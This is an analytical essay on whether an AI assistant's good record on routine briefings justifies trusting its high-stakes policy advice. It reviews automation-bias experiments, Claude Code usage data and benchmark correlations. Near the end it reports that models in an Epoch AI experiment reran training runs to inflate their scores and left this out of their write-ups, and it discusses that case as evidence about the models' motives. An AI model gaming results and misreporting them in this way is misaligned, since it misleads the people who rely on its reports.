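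Professional training does not seem to solve the problem either. The randomized trial in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, posted in 2025, tested whether flawed chatbot advice would mislead doctors. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70 percent did. One group got suggestions without errors, while the other got suggestions to which the researchers had added clinically significant errors.

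Patel, who writes a newsletter on healthcare innovation, reports that doctors given error-free chatbot advice scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, while those given flawed advice scored 14 percentage points lower. The second group's top diagnosis was also correct less often, by 18.3 percentage points. Some of this difference may come from good advice helping the first group, since the trial did not compare either group with doctors who had no chatbot. The doctors also knew that no real patient would suffer.

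*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 percent. Experience helped, but even the experts often followed wrong advice on a task they knew well.

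### Warnings from experience and visible errors

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) found that, in national security, people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, while people with a little more knowledge were prone to automation bias. The bias leveled off among those who knew the most. If this pattern holds for the official, months of briefings could move her from wariness to overreliance, unless she also learns how and where AI systems fail.

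*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people from the United States Military Academy with the general public. The military group was better calibrated and less prone to automation bias. The paper attributes this to training in decision-making and in AI, though people who enter a military academy may also differ from the public in other ways. Still, the results suggest that professionals may not behave like the online volunteers in most other experiments.

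People who advise caution about AI may still follow its advice for reasons they consider their own. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in the military, found that participants often questioned a robot adviser's moral understanding. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None described following it blindly, and those who agreed with it gave their own reasons, such as that fewer people would die. But the advice may have drawn their attention to those reasons. It may have influenced them more than their stated distrust suggests, as in the experiment that Everett and colleagues described.

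Visible errors seem to lower trust more reliably than a serious setting does. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) asked 364 people to imagine being either military operators looking for security risks or moderators protecting children on social media. Each person saw an AI classify 14 images with at most one mistake, always a false alarm, and then rated their trust in it from 1 to 5.

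The military setting by itself did not significantly change trust. Average trust was 3.03 in the groups assigned to severe errors and 3.27 in those assigned to mild ones. It was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe error came last. In the military setting, people who saw a severe error at the end trusted the AI 0.85 points less than people who saw no error. In the social media setting, the difference was 0.55 points and not statistically significant. Freel and colleagues conclude that people are less forgiving when the stakes are higher, but they found no significant interaction with the setting in their main analysis, so the gap between 0.85 and 0.55 could be due to chance.

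One serious mistake at the end damaged the AI's reputation, even after thirteen correct classifications. But participants could see that mistake, while the official may never see one in the policy advice she receives. If people become cautious mainly after serious errors, she may become cautious only after a decision has visibly gone wrong.

### Why caution appears in some settings and not others

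One explanation is that people judge imagined danger more calmly than danger they feel. This fits the two evacuation experiments, where people rejected a bad guide on a screen but followed one through smoke. A gap between what people say and what they do does not fully explain the difference. *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) found a strong correlation (0.745) between people's stated trust in a robot and their decision to use it in a virtual maze. Surveys may predict choices fairly well in imagined situations but badly in real ones.

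Little evidence comes from real situations. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomized research on doctors' use of language models for diagnosis has used written cases or structured tasks instead of live consultations. Its own study used simulated consultations.

Time pressure could also make people follow advice they would otherwise question, but it is neither enough to cause overreliance nor necessary for it. People in the virtual office had only 30 seconds to escape, and most still ignored the robot that had guided them badly. Holbrook's participants could look at the final image for as long as they liked, and they still changed most of their answers when the robot disagreed.

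Uncertainty about one's own judgment explains Holbrook's results better. In the laboratory experiment, participants who kept their answer after the robot disagreed were initially 66 percent confident on average, compared with 49 percent for those who changed it. People who doubt their own answer have less reason to keep it when an adviser disagrees.

High stakes do not remove this reason to defer. Suppose the official and the assistant disagree on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent. She thinks she has a 62 percent chance of being right on such questions. She would give the assistant 60 percent without the briefings, but her experience with them has raised this to 65. If either mistake would do equal harm, she should follow whoever is more likely to be right. The 5-point spillover therefore switches her from her own answer to the assistant's, whether a mistake would cost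 a thousand dollars or a billion.

Stakes matter more when one mistake is much worse than the other. If wrongly approving a policy would do ten times as much harm as wrongly rejecting it, a decision-maker should approve it only if she is more than 10/11, or about 91 percent, sure that it is right. Raising her confidence in the recommendation from 60 to 65 percent would not change her decision, but raising it from 88 to 93 percent would.

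Holbrook's participants showed a similar reluctance to take irreversible action and were more easily persuaded not to kill than to kill. In both experiments, the odds that they would go against their first identification when deciding whether to fire were about twice as high if they had first identified an enemy rather than civilians. An official might likewise resist advice to approve an irreversible policy but too readily accept advice to wait, even when waiting is more dangerous.

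Higher stakes also make checking more valuable, because an undetected error would do more harm. But people need some way to check. Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory of the image to check against. Filiz's students could choose a human expert, and survey participants could express distrust without finding an alternative. If the official can postpone the decision or ask an independent expert, high stakes may lead her to do so. If she has to decide alone that afternoon, she may feel more worried and still follow the assistant.

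Accountability could make an official more or less cautious about following an AI assistant's advice. If she expects to explain her reasoning to a legislature, she has more reason to look for weaknesses in the advice. But if her department has approved the assistant and her colleagues use it, following the advice may be easier to defend than overruling it, especially if her own choice turns out badly. Most participants in these experiments did not have to defend their decisions to anyone who could punish them, so the results are weak evidence about which pressure would be stronger.

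### The missing experiment

None of these studies varied the stakes after a period of successful routine use. The smoke experiment came closest, because people used the robot for a routine task before the emergency. But they spent only a few minutes with it, and everyone faced the same emergency. Dratsch's radiologists saw ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one, but the stakes stayed the same. In *The Development of Overtrust*, participants imagined relying on a robot to feed their cat while they were on vacation. The robot succeeded several times and then failed, but the cat's survival was at stake throughout.

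The missing experiment would have people use an assistant for several weeks on tasks they could check. Researchers would randomly give half of them an assistant that was almost always right and the other half one that made noticeable errors. Everyone would then get the same unfamiliar question, with advice they could not check. For a random half of each group, a correct decision would send $1 to a hospital, and for the rest it would send $1,000. The wording, advice and time limit would be the same for both amounts.

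The advice should be wrong for half the people in every group, so that researchers can tell overreliance from sensible reliance. Participants would estimate how likely the advice was to be right before seeing it, and could then pay for a second opinion before deciding. A comparison group with no routine experience of the AI would show whether a good record raises trust or a bad one lowers it.

The table gives made-up rates at which people might follow the advice.

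| Routine record | Low stakes | High stakes, if spillover remains | High stakes, if spillover disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 70% | 50% | 45% |
| Poor | 60% | 40% | 45% |

In both high-stakes columns, people follow the advice less often than at low stakes, but the stakes remove the effect of the routine record only in the last one. To distinguish these two outcomes, a study would have to vary people's earlier experience as well as the stakes.

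The experiment would have to be large because each person can face the surprise decision only once, and a yes-or-no choice carries little information. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that high stakes had removed a 10-percentage-point spillover, researchers would need about 780 people in each of the four main groups, or about 3,100 in total. The donations alone could cost $1.6 million. For a 5-point spillover, they would need about 12,500 people in total.

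Comparing participants' estimates would require fewer people. If estimates on a scale from 0 to 100 had a standard deviation of 20 points, about 2,000 people would be enough to detect that high stakes had removed a 5-point spillover. A study of that size could show whether high stakes change how much people trust the advice, but would probably be too small to show whether they change how often people follow it.

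## How reliance changes as people use AI assistants for months

Most of these experiments lasted an hour or less, while the official has used her assistant for months. Records of actual use cover longer periods and show what people delegate in their own work. The most detailed records come from Anthropic, which sells the AI assistant Claude and has a commercial interest in how people interpret them.

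### Approving each step or watching the whole

Claude Code is an agent that writes and runs software for a user. During the period covered by Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), it asked for permission before each action unless the user turned on automatic approval. The paper reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent for people with about 750 sessions.

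Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people who had used it about ten times. A turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops.

The first result, that people check individual actions less as they gain experience, looks like complacency but could also be a reasoned change of method. A user who approves every step rarely needs to interrupt, because they can refuse a bad one at the prompt. If they let the agent run instead, they have to watch the work as a whole and step in when it goes wrong. Anthropic favors the second explanation and takes the interruptions as a sign of active monitoring.

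The change of method could account for the whole rise in interruptions. Suppose people interrupt 1 percent of turns when they approve each step and 21 percent when they don't, and both kinds of session have equally many turns:

new users: 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21% = 5%

experienced users: 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 21% = 9%

In this example, experience makes nobody more or less watchful within either kind of session. People only move from one kind to the other.

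Interruptions are also a poor measure of how many errors people miss. By Claude's own classification, only 32 percent of them supplied missing technical context or a correction, and another 17 percent came when Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. If experienced users give Claude harder work, on which it makes more mistakes, they could interrupt more often and still miss a larger share of those mistakes.

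Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) has better evidence on missed errors. In a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. That looks like complacency developing within a single session, although people who click through quickly also reach more prompts, which could explain part of the drop. The testers also had less reason to care because they were not working on their own projects.

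Anthropic published these figures to argue for replacing most approval prompts with an automated check. The figures also make the users' switch look more reasonable, because a person who catches one dangerous command in twenty loses little protection by no longer approving each step. Complacency may come first, making users' checks so ineffective that it becomes sensible to give them up.

In ordinary use, people approved 97 percent of permission prompts but rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented. Most of the commands in those prompts were probably safe, and a user may reject a sound plan because she wants something else. Still, the gap suggests that a habit of approving small steps doesn't fully carry over to larger choices. This is somewhat reassuring because the official's policy question is closer to a plan than to a command.

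People also kept control of most larger choices in Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. They made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do and 20 percent of those about how to do it. Claude took about 12 actions per instruction for users who showed expert knowledge of a task and about 5 for novices. This suggests that carelessness alone doesn't explain delegation, since the people best able to spot mistakes delegated the most. Experts also got better results and recovered more often when a session ran into trouble.

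All of this concerns software, where people can run the code and see whether it works. In fields where checking an answer takes as much expertise as producing it, Anthropic expects people to shift more slowly from approving each step to supervising the whole task, or expects the shift to take a different form. Policy advice is at least that hard to check.

### From simple tasks to design and planning

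Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*. Participants tended to delegate tasks that were dull, low-stakes or easy to check, and many said they handed over harder work over time. One started with basic questions about a programming language and ended up using Claude Code for all coding. But more than half of those surveyed said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20 percent of their work.

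Another engineer compared the process to learning to rely on Google Maps. They first used it only for unfamiliar routes, then for mostly familiar ones, and finally for the daily commute, taking whatever detour it suggested. Similarly, they had first asked Claude for code in a language they didn't know, and wrote the code in the familiar language themselves.

The engineer first relied on AI for the work they knew least about, because help was most useful there, and later used it for work they could have judged alone. This is almost the reverse of moving from checkable tasks to uncheckable ones. Other staff kept to familiar work so that they could verify the output. A security engineer described a proposal from Claude that was clever but dangerous in a way that only someone with experience would have recognized.

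Staff consistently said they kept strategic thinking for themselves, along with design decisions that depended on taste or knowledge of the organization, but many called this boundary a "moving target". Between February and August 2025, design and planning grew from 1 to 10 percent of Claude Code use at the company.

In the Claude Code sessions that Anthropic analyzed, the share spent on writing documents or analyzing data roughly doubled between October 2025 and April 2026, from about 10 to 20 percent. Some people who began with code may have come to trust Claude with other work, but newcomers from other professions could also explain the increase.

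Spillover may have had little to do with either change, because Claude was also getting better. Anthropic gives Claude's improvement as one possible reason for the growth in design and planning. Claude's research judgment improved later too. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment on choosing the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgment 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026.

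Staff could also learn about each new kind of task by trying it. Good results with debugging may persuade an engineer to ask Claude for a design for the first time. If the first five designs are good, the sixth request mostly reflects experience with designs rather than debugging. Spillover therefore matters most for the first request, and the official makes only a first request. Usage totals don't separate first requests from later ones.

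The interviews also have weaknesses. Responses were not anonymous, the participants worked for the company whose product they were describing, and the interviewers took the first 53 people who replied, which may have favored enthusiasts.

### Asking for advice

The student experiment by Pochampally and colleagues lasted only 45 minutes, but the differences between its tasks help explain what people are willing to delegate. The table gives the researchers' labels and the students' average ratings on a scale of 1 to 5.

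| Task | Privacy risk | Stakes | Reversible? | Trust | Wish for the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | Low | Low | Yes | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | Moderate | No | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Recommend one of three internships | Low | Moderate | Yes | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | Low | Yes | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | Moderate | High | No | 3.80 | 2.40 |

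Trust was highest for the internship recommendation, although it differed little among the four tasks other than the email. The students could reject the recommendation, so they felt little need for the agent to ask permission. This reasoning makes sense for an agent's actions, but it could give false comfort about advice. A student who accepts the wrong internship or an official who follows a recommendation may be unable to undo the decision.

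The submission check does not show that people trust the agent just as much when the stakes are high. The researchers labeled it irreversible, but the agent submitted nothing, so no task combined high stakes with an irreversible action by the agent. If everyone did the tasks in the listed order, the check also came after four mostly successful tasks, which could have raised trust.

Anthropic (2026) gave three outside research groups access to aggregated data on its users' conversations with Claude. A Stanford University team found that people delegated consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, in over half of the conversations. They were most likely to do so when they wanted professional guidance, particularly on legal or financial questions. People set the direction in nearly three quarters of conversations, and they usually adapted Claude's output instead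 of using it word for word.

These conversations are a snapshot from April and May 2026. They do not show whether someone who asked about a will had spent the previous months asking for recipes, or whether they followed the advice.

An Economic Index report from Anthropic (2026) compares newer users with those who had signed up at least six months earlier. The longer-standing users brought harder tasks and had more successful conversations. They were less likely to hand over a whole task with a single instruction and more likely to work through it with Claude. This suggests that long use does not always make people passive. It is compatible with the rise in automatic approval, since a person can argue with a chatbot over every paragraph of an essay and still let an agent edit files without asking permission.

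None of these studies follows the same people from routine help to medical, financial or legal advice. A study that did would need to record each person's first serious question, their experience with the assistant up to that point, and what they did with the answer.

Records of harm have a different gap. They may omit poor policy recommendations because nobody can show that the AI was wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues used three language models to classify 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. Incidents involving overreliance became more common between 2015 and 2025 as people used AI more widely. In one well-known case, lawyers filed a brief citing six cases that a chatbot had made up. Such mistakes come to light because a judge or an opponent can look up the citation.

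### Officials who consult chatbots

In August 2025 Ulf Kristersson, then Sweden's prime minister, told the newspaper *Dagens industri* that he often used ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat for a second opinion. He said he might ask what others had done, or whether the government should think the opposite. Two months later Major General William Taylor, who led the US Eighth Army in South Korea, told reporters that he and his chatbot had become "really close lately", according to *Business Insider*. He said he used AI to examine how he made decisions as a commander, including decisions that affect readiness.

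The best record is the ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary. *New Scientist* obtained it through a freedom-of-information request and published details in March 2025. Kyle had asked ChatGPT to explain terms such as "quantum" and "antimatter" and to suggest podcasts he might appear on. He had also asked why small and medium-sized businesses were slow to adopt AI, which is a policy question. His department said that ChatGPT did not replace the advice he received from officials.

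Like the official, Kyle asked one assistant both routine questions and a policy question. But his history does not show that good answers to the routine questions led him to ask the policy one. As technology minister, he might have asked about AI adoption on his first day with the tool. Kristersson's "often" and Taylor's "lately" suggest regular use, but neither man said how many answers he had checked or whether he had found mistakes. The reports also do not identify a decision that would have gone differently without the chatbot.

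These cases show that senior people consult general-purpose chatbots about their public work. They aren't evidence of how common this is, because they came to light through an interview, a remark to reporters and a records request.

### Why usage records cannot isolate spillover

Automatic approval could be more common among experienced users even if no individual changed their behavior. Suppose 1,000 people start using Claude Code, of whom 200 always approve everything automatically and 800 never do. If 150 of the first group and 225 of the second reach 750 sessions, the share who approve automatically rises from 20 percent of those who started to 40 percent of those who remain (150/375).

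This kind of selection is a serious possibility. Anthropic's figures, published on February 18, 2026, cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day, which is unlikely to be typical of users after a few months. Experience seems to lead people to use automatic approval, but automatic approval also makes it easier to run many sessions, so it may have contributed to that experience.

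The mix of users changes too. The number of people using Claude Code doubled between January and mid-February 2026, while its longest uninterrupted turns became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests that newcomers may have changed the average and that people may have returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work, neither of which would mean that anyone trusted Claude less.

People can have good reason to oversee an AI assistant less as it improves. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Staff may have stepped in less because there was less to correct. The work also changed. Over the seven months that Anthropic studied, the share of Claude Code sessions devoted to fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 percent, and the estimated value of the average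 session rose by 27 percent.

Comparing users of the same model in the same week would remove some of these problems, but not the differences between people. The Economic Index report compares long-standing and newer users on the same narrow tasks, controlling for model and country, and still finds that long-standing users have a success rate about 4 percentage points higher. Anthropic says this may reflect learning, but also notes that early adopters selected themselves and that the data leave out people who quit. The long-standing group therefore excludes anyone who found Claude useless in the first month and stopped using it.

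A company could get better evidence of spillover by running a randomized test, as software firms often do before releasing a new version. It could give a random half of its users a better model for routine tasks for a month, then give everyone the same model. If the first half then asked for more legal or strategic advice than the other half, their earlier experience would be the likely cause, because the groups were chosen at random. The difference could also reflect a general change in how people used the assistant, so the company would also have to ask users how much they trusted it on each kind of question.

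Even then, the company would see the official's request but not her decision. In another study, of conversations that might distort people's beliefs or actions, Anthropic says that snapshots of use cannot directly confirm harm. If the official asks for a recommendation and then rejects it, the log may look the same as if she had approved the policy.

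## How much spillover a good track record justifies

Even if a company ran that test and found that better routine work made people trust strategic advice more, this wouldn't show that those people were making a mistake. Biswas and colleagues expect rational users to judge a general-purpose system afresh on each task because its performance may differ between tasks. But that is right only if performance on one task is no guide at all to performance on another, and the possibility of differences only makes it an imperfect guide.

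The experiment can't settle what participants should have expected. The scripted assistant used each accuracy level once, so the two remaining tasks averaged 45 percent accuracy after the 90 percent task and 75 percent after the 30 percent task. Someone who knew the script would therefore have expected the reverse of carryover, but participants didn't know it and had to rely on their general beliefs about AI assistants.

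### A model of warranted spillover

Suppose the assistants that the official's department might have bought differ in how well they do routine work and how well they do a novel task, such as giving policy advice. Measure both abilities in standard deviations from the average assistant, and assume they are jointly normal with correlation r. If her assistant turns out to be 1 standard deviation better than she expected on routine work, then for the novel task

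expected ability = r

share of the variance remaining = 1 − r²

The table gives results for several correlations. The last column is the chance that an assistant with this excellent routine record is still below average at the novel task.

| Correlation r | Expected ability on the novel task | Variance remaining | Chance of being below average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.3 | +0.3 | 91% | 38% |
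| 0.5 | +0.5 | 75% | 28% |
| 0.8 | +0.8 | 36% | 9% |

At a correlation of 0.3, the official should expect slightly better policy advice than she did on her first day, but be almost as unsure about it. At 0.8, she can learn a good deal about the advice from the briefings.

She should change her expectation of the model's policy advice only if its briefings were better or worse than she expected. If she bought a leading model expecting excellent briefings, then 300 excellent briefings make her a little more certain of her original expectation but give her no reason to raise it.

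In the main model of Biswas and colleagues, about 0.3 of a difference in belief carried over to the next task. If assistants vary equally widely on both tasks, that is the right amount when the correlation between the tasks, r, is 0.3, too little when r is higher, and too much when r is lower. If assistants vary more on the novel task, even a low correlation can justify it, because the warranted carryover in percentage points is r times the ratio of the novel task's spread to the routine task's. For example, if assistants typically differ by 5 points on briefings and 15 points on policy advice, a correlation of only 0.1 warrants a carryover of 0.3.

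The participants may have carried over too little. Raising accuracy on one task from 30 to 90 percent raised their starting estimate for the next by only about 5 to 11 points. A Bayesian whose starting estimate was worth five observations would finish the 30 and 90 percent tasks with estimates about 40 points apart. If r is 0.3 and the spreads are equal, her starting estimates for the next task should differ by 12 points. Learning too slowly from the first task would leave participants with less to carry over.

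### How closely AI abilities go together

The value of r is an empirical question, and researchers have studied something close to it. Psychologists have long known that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and they call the ability behind this pattern a general factor. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) found a general factor in language models too, across 591 models and 12 tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75 percent of the variance in 156 models' scores on 10 benchmarks.

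In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analyzed 12 benchmarks from a leaderboard as it stood in July 2026. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79. Four of the benchmarks stand in for paid professional work or multi-step tasks with software tools. A simple average of a model's other scores explained 77 percent of the variance in its scores on these four.

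With r near 0.8, a carryover of 0.3 would be much too low. But part of the correlation arises because newer and larger models are better at nearly everything, and the official already knows that her model is recent and leading. She needs to know whether an assistant that writes better briefings than similar models also gives better policy advice than they do.

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in such benchmark data is partly a proxy for model size. Zhu reports that adjusting for size lowered the average correlation in Kearns's data from 0.64 to 0.48. When Zhu adjusted for release date instead, the first factor's share of the variance that the benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5 to 59.6 percent, though the data are also compatible with no fall. If each benchmark tracked release date as closely as that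 factor did, Zhu's average correlation of 0.79 would drop to about 0.58.

Some pairs of abilities may be much less related. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.04 between a coding test and a test of difficult general knowledge. This is weak evidence, since some of the paper's correlations rest on as few as five models.

A correlation of 0.5 is a reasonable guess for two benchmarked tasks across a set of comparable models. It is probably lower between briefings and irreversible policy decisions. Benchmarks cover only tasks that somebody can score, which are also the easiest to train for. Nobody can measure the correlation the official needs without a score for the policy advice, and no such score exists. The correlation is unlikely to be zero, though, since both tasks require reading documents correctly.

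A model can answer one question correctly and still fail a nearly identical one. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in families of four near-identical versions. The best five models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. But when a model had to answer all four versions correctly four times each, the average fell to 85.8 percent. The researchers kept only questions that some model had already failed, so these figures overstate how often models fail at simple tasks. Human volunteers got 91 percent right.

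If every attempt had an independent 97 percent chance of success, a model would get all 16 right in only 61 percent of families. The actual share is much higher, so the failures must cluster in particular questions or families. If the official's assistant is similar, a clean record on one kind of question is good evidence about that kind, but the assistant may fail repeatedly on some other kinds.

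### Good engineering and poor research judgment

Open-ended research resembles policy advice more than most benchmarks do, because a researcher has to decide what evidence would settle a question and when to abandon an approach. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and a further budget for running experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

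The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested promising ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. When automated reviewers pointed out flaws in the research design, the agents mostly added caveats and carried on. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. However, Kirgis and colleagues saw nearly all the same failures when they repeated one of the projects with a different model and different software.

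*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a similar result from the research group Epoch AI. Two models each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training did better but still did not match the human method.

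The latest models also fall short on ordinary office work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six of them on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees, including the two that lead its general index of AI capabilities.

These results show that the average model is worse at open-ended work than at engineering. They don't show that r is low, because the models that are best at engineering could still be the best at research. To estimate r, someone would have to grade many models on both. The results do justify a lower starting expectation for open-ended tasks, so the official should begin with modest expectations of the policy advice, then raise them by whatever the briefings warrant. If she starts from her opinion of the briefings and subtracts a little for difficulty, she will probably expect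 too much of the advice.

### Calibrated trust and sufficient trust

Even if the correlation were perfect, and the official could learn as much about the policy advice from each briefing as from a policy case, her record would be too short for her to act on the recommendation without review.

If a policymaker thinks the assistant's policy advice is right 70 percent of the time, and it is, her trust is calibrated, but she would be reckless to approve an irreversible policy on that advice alone. Her trust is sufficient when it is high enough, and backed by enough evidence, to justify skipping the review.

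An assistant with error rate p gets n cases right in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, so after n cases without an error, a user can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is no higher than about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 briefings without an error, the limit is 3/300, or 1 percent.

That sounds low until she considers what an error would cost. By the checking rule, if one undetected error does as much harm as 10,000 reviews cost, a review is worthwhile unless the error rate is below 1 in 10,000. To establish that, she needs

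3/n = 1/10,000, so n = 30,000

clean cases, or 100 times as many as she has. At ten a day, 250 days a year, they would take 12 years. If only irreversible policy decisions counted and she made three a year, they would take 10,000 years.

The rule of three includes a margin of safety because it uses nearly the worst plausible error rate. Laplace's estimate uses the average, so it would let her stop after about 10,000 clean cases. But the stricter test is hard to pass even for a system that is reliable enough. An assistant with an error rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 has only a 5 percent chance of getting through 30,000 cases without a mistake, and one with a tenth of that error rate has a 74 percent chance. A single error along the way would raise the requirement to about 47,000 cases.

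Each case also has to be relevant and known to be free of errors, so a briefing that nobody checked doesn't count. Work by last year's model is only partly relevant to this year's, and the department would probably replace its assistant many times in the 12 years it would take to collect 30,000 briefings. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities they track are becoming harder to measure.

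If the correlation is less than perfect, no number of briefings can remove all of the official's uncertainty about the policy advice. Suppose her starting view of that advice is worth five observations, and she then learns exactly how good the assistant is at briefings. This reduces her uncertainty about the policy advice as much as seeing the results of about nine policy recommendations if r is 0.8, and about half of one if r is 0.3.

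This demanding standard applies only to skipping review, not to giving the advice some weight. Review can also miss errors, and the official may still do better by following the advice if the assistant's judgment is better than hers.

### When a track record justifies deference

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) presents a stronger version of that argument, the track-record argument, which the philosophers Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski developed for human authorities. According to this argument, when an authority reliably outperforms you, you will be right most often by replacing your own reasons with its verdict, because mixing in your own judgment only lowers your accuracy.

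For example, suppose an adviser is right on 90 percent of yes-or-no questions and the official on 60 percent, with independent errors. If she always follows the adviser, she is right 90 percent of the time. If she sides with herself in half of their disagreements, she is right 75 percent of the time.

Lange calls the view that users should replace their own reasons in this way AI preemptionism, and argues that three objections to deferring to human authorities are even stronger for AI:

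- An authority may not have considered everything the user knows. The official may have heard yesterday that the agency responsible for the policy is about to lose half its staff. An AI's general success could lead her to assume that it has already allowed for such things.
- Deference can trap people in a bad source of belief. A human expert may hesitate or contradict accepted methods, but an AI system may give no such signs of trouble, and it may also shape what else its users read.
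- A user who gives up her own reasons may get none in return. If the system provides only a verdict, she no longer understands why she believes what she does.

The last objection applies more to a system that only labels X-rays than to an assistant that gives reasons for its recommendation, though those reasons may not be what produced the recommendation. The objection about missing information is the most serious for the official because it can apply even when the adviser has an excellent track record.

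Lange's alternative is a total evidence view, in which the user weighs the AI's output alongside their other reasons. Suppose the official thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the policy is right, and the assistant, which she expects to be right on 65 percent of such questions, recommends it. If the assistant's errors are independent of her reasons, Bayes' rule raises her estimate to 44 percent. This is a considerable increase, but the estimate is still far too low for her to approve the policy.

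Lange proposes that users defer to a proven AI authority by default, but withhold or reconsider deference if the question lies outside the system's validated domain, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user has reasons that the system plausibly did not consider. This default is in slight tension with the total evidence view, because a user who simply defers is no longer weighing reasons. But under the first condition, the official would not defer on the policy, because nobody has validated the assistant on policy decisions.

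That verdict depends on where she draws the boundary of the domain. The policy question is clearly outside "summaries of legislation", but it is inside "government work", and under that broader label the 300 briefings seem to justify deference. The correlation model is a better way to draw the line because it uses how well success on one task predicts success on the other, regardless of how the tasks are labeled. It also allows for degrees, whereas a task is either inside a validated domain or outside it.

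Lange concludes that few current AI systems would easily qualify as authorities. The closest are narrow tools, such as medical imaging systems that have gone through rigorous clinical validation and that doctors can second-guess.

### Competence and motive

Lange borrows the philosopher Christoph Jäger's definition of an authority as someone "able, and prepared" to help a person reach their goals in a particular domain. The 300 briefings are mainly evidence of ability. An adviser also has to use that ability for the user's goal rather than, say, to get a good rating or serve its developer's interests.

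Epoch AI's experiment shows that competence doesn't guarantee honesty. Both models reran almost identical training runs so that chance would make a useless method look better. Owen and Bye report that the models' transcripts included acknowledgments that this would inflate the scores. In Fable 5's transcript, the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up left them out. Owen and Bye are unsure how far this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behavior, but readers who relied on the write-ups would have thought the methods worked.

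The models misled people on a task at which they were failing. Routine work rarely creates that situation, because an honest, accurate summary also earns a good rating. Suppose the official thinks there is a 5 percent chance that her assistant would present a weak analysis as a strong one whenever nobody could check it. An honest assistant and a misleading one would both have produced 300 good briefings, so her estimate should still be 5 percent. If every misleading recommendation were wrong, that risk alone would be 500 times the limit of 1 in 10,000, and more briefings would not reduce it.

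Evidence about motive has to come from cases where an honest adviser and a misleading one would behave differently. The official might have seen the assistant admit it could not find a figure, tell her that her favorite proposal would fail, or criticize its own developer. A few such cases could be better evidence of its honesty than hundreds of correct dates, although an assistant could still behave differently when the stakes are higher or it is less likely to be caught.

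Evidence of a bad motive can also justify far more spillover than an ordinary mistake. If the assistant misreads a table, the official should worry mostly about other tables. If it invents a source to hide a gap in its research, she has reason to doubt every answer she cannot check, including the policy recommendation, even if skill at briefings has almost nothing to do with skill at policy.

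## Ways to keep trust tied to the type of decision

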